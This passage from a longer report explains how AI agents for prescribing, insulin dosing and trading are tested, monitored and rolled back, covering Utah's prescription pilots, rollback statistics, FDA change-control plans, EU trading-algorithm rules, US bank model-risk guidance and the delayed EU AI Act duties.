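To leave stage 1, the system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy or severe acne, that requires the system to block the prescription or refer the patient to a clinician. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives smaller numbers of 100 patients in stage 1 and about 500 in stage 2, citing Nolla's medical adviser Zaid Fadul.

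A hundred patients would be a weak test of the hard stops. If only five of them had a hard stop, a system that caught all five could still miss up to 45% of such patients. Testers can partly make up for this with invented cases, and Fadul said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

Utah's pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions, run by the company Legion Health, has a stricter requirement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, so they can disagree on at most four. A system with a true disagreement rate of 1% would have an 89% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 4% would have about a 3% chance.

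A system can also meet an overall count without being tested on every type of treatment. A third company, Doctronic, could originally move to lighter review after 250 renewals in total, so its system could have qualified mainly on common drugs and then renewed rarer ones with little checking. The state has since changed the rule to require 250 renewals for each group of medicines.

Agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure because doctors disagree with each other. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah office therefore expects companies to publish how often the AI disagrees with doctors, alongside a measured rate of how often doctors disagree with each other. A 5% disagreement rate for the AI would be unremarkable if doctors disagreed with each other in 6% of cases, but worrying if they disagreed in 1%. Even perfect agreement would not show that patients do better than under ordinary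 care.

### What to monitor after release

Zhao recommends tracking data quality, the distribution of actions, overrides, uncertainty and outcomes, including outcomes for separate patient groups. The table applies these recommendations to healthcare and finance.

| | Dosing agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or late readings, patients unlike those in training | Missing or late prices, volatility outside the trained range |
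| Actions | Average dose, sudden changes in dose, overrides | Number of orders, cancellations, size of positions |
| Outcomes | Low glucose, deaths, results by patient group | Trading costs, losses, unfilled orders |
| Grounds for immediate rollback | A dose above a fixed limit, or a serious unexplained harm | A position above its limit, or a loss beyond a set amount |

Monitoring inputs and actions can reveal a problem before anyone is harmed. If a laboratory switches its glucose readings from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre, a normal value of 7 becomes 126. A simple range check would catch this immediately, without waiting for a count of deaths after 90 days.

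Monitoring needs to break averages down by group, because an average can hide harm to a small group. If the rate of a complication doubles from 2% to 4% among 5% of patients and stays at 2% among the rest, the overall rate rises only to 2.1%.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version or to ordinary practice. In Utah's care pilots, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors then go back to reviewing every prescription. Switching off a trading agent is harder because its positions remain open. A bank that stops a hedging agent still holds the risk the agent was managing, so the rollback plan has to name someone who can take over the hedging.

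### Choosing a rollback threshold

Suppose an insulin agent treats 200 new patients a week, and 2% of them normally have an episode of dangerously low glucose. The hospital expects four cases a week, but chance alone will produce more in some weeks. It wants to know quickly if the true rate doubles to 4%. The table shows how three thresholds would perform.

| Weekly cases that trigger rollback | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a doubled rate within four weeks |
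|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 93% | 96% |
| 10 or more | 32% | 73% |
| 12 or more | 4% | 37% |

A threshold of 8 would almost certainly interrupt a sound agent during the year, while a threshold of 12 would miss most real problems for at least a month.

Adding up cases over longer periods helps. The hospital could check the total every four weeks, when it expects 16 cases, and roll back at 28. This rule would have about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year and a 79% chance of detecting a doubled rate after four full weeks. A sensible plan might also have doctors examine the cases, without stopping the agent, whenever the weekly count reaches 8. Any death that the agent might have caused should be reviewed immediately, whatever the count.

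These calculations assume that cases are independent and that new patients are as ill as earlier ones. If the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, the count may rise even if the agent performs no worse. The hospital would then need to adjust for severity or compare the results with those of similar patients under ordinary care.

### Why a learning agent needs new tests

An agent that updates every week has 52 policies in a year, so a trial of the January version is only indirect evidence about the December version. Retraining can also leave failures that can be found only by searching again, as it did with He and colleagues' simulated walker.

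A safer arrangement is to freeze the agent in use and train a candidate replacement separately. Before release, developers test the candidate on recent cases, search it for failures again and run it silently. They also need fresh test cases from time to time, because picking the best of many candidates on the same test set favours lucky ones, as it does with backtests.

Once doctors follow an agent's advice, new records contain fewer examples of the alternatives. If the agent wrongly avoids a drug, the records used to train the next version may therefore contain little evidence that the drug works.

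### US rules on changes to medical software

In the United States, software intended to treat disease generally counts as a medical device, although the law exempts some software functions. Significant changes to a device can require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers can submit a predetermined change control plan so that the FDA can review planned changes in advance.

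The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. In the 2024 version, the methods cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

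A plan for a dosing agent might allow retraining once a year on new records. The manufacturer would specify a test on hospitals that supplied no training data, the lowest acceptable result for each patient group and the procedure for returning to the old version. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that some changes still require a new submission. Extending an adult dosing agent to children would probably require one, because it changes which patients the device is for.

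### EU rules on trading algorithms

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the EU's detailed rules for investment firms that use algorithmic trading. Before deploying an algorithm or substantially updating it, a firm must test that it behaves as intended, follows the trading venue's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading, including under stressed conditions. The firm must keep its testing environment separate from live trading and set limits in advance on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the size and number of its orders, its positions and the number of venues it uses.

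The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It has to monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the relevant event, and review its systems every year. The annual stress tests include running the systems with twice the highest number of messages handled in the previous six months.

These rules are binding, but they are meant to protect the market. They don't require a firm to show that a strategy's past profits were more than luck. A badly overfitted agent could pass every required test and then lose the firm's money without disrupting the market. Cancelling its unexecuted orders would not reverse its completed trades.

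### US guidance for banks

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists possible checks on a model, including tests on data from outside the development sample and from later periods. Banks generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need prevents this, the regulators suggest precautions such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. They also describe comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and adjusting or rebuilding the model if its performance deteriorates.

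The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is not enforceable in itself. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators exclude "generative AI and agentic AI" from the guidance but do not define either term, so it is unclear whether the guidance covers a trading agent trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent may turn market data into estimates of value, like a traditional model, but it can also act without waiting for a person. The regulators leave banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems under their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI.

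### The postponed parts of the EU AI Act

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", National Law Review, July 2026). The earlier date applies to systems used for purposes listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance or triaging emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. Most dosing agents would probably fall under the later date. The Act does not list trading on financial markets as a high-risk use.

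Providers of high-risk systems will have to test them before sale against predefined measures and thresholds, allow for human oversight and monitor performance afterwards. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. Until these duties apply, EU medical-device law still governs dosing software.

### Is staged testing too slow?

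Delaying a useful tool can harm patients who would have benefited from it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that poorly calibrated rules could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, among other businesses, and was commenting on generative AI. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) reports that Zachary Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, also wants to keep regulation from holding up AI. His office points to shortages that leave up to 500,000 Utah residents without adequate mental healthcare.

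Others think Utah is moving too fast. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that even a routine refill requires a clinician to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raised the concern that such pilots make human review occasional instead of continuous. Both letters predate the acne pilot. The state has since set up regular meetings with a working group from the board.

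Many of the testing stages need few resources compared with a randomised trial. Developers can check the reward, the records and the value estimates without involving new patients, and a silent trial leaves treatment unchanged. A randomised trial that measures deaths needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. The Shanghai insulin trial could be far smaller because it measured glucose. Repeating a mortality trial for every update would be impractical, which is a good argument for plans that set out limited changes in advance.

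Whether a delay harms or protects patients depends on whether the agent works. Delaying a sepsis policy for 10,000 patients would lead to about 200 more deaths if the policy would lower mortality by two percentage points, and would prevent about 200 if it would raise mortality by the same amount. Retrospective evidence is a poor way to tell these cases apart, since every study that Otten and colleagues reviewed favoured the agent. The case for a trial is therefore much stronger than the case for a quick release when a policy could kill patients.

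A lighter process makes sense where mistakes are mild and easy to reverse, as with most acne creams or reminder messages. A trading firm risking its own money can reasonably accept more uncertainty than one investing its clients' savings, provided its orders do not endanger the wider market. Staged testing doesn't have to add much delay when an organisation can't introduce an agent everywhere at once. If a hospital group has to install the software one site at a time, choosing the order at random gives it a comparison group without making patients wait longer on average.
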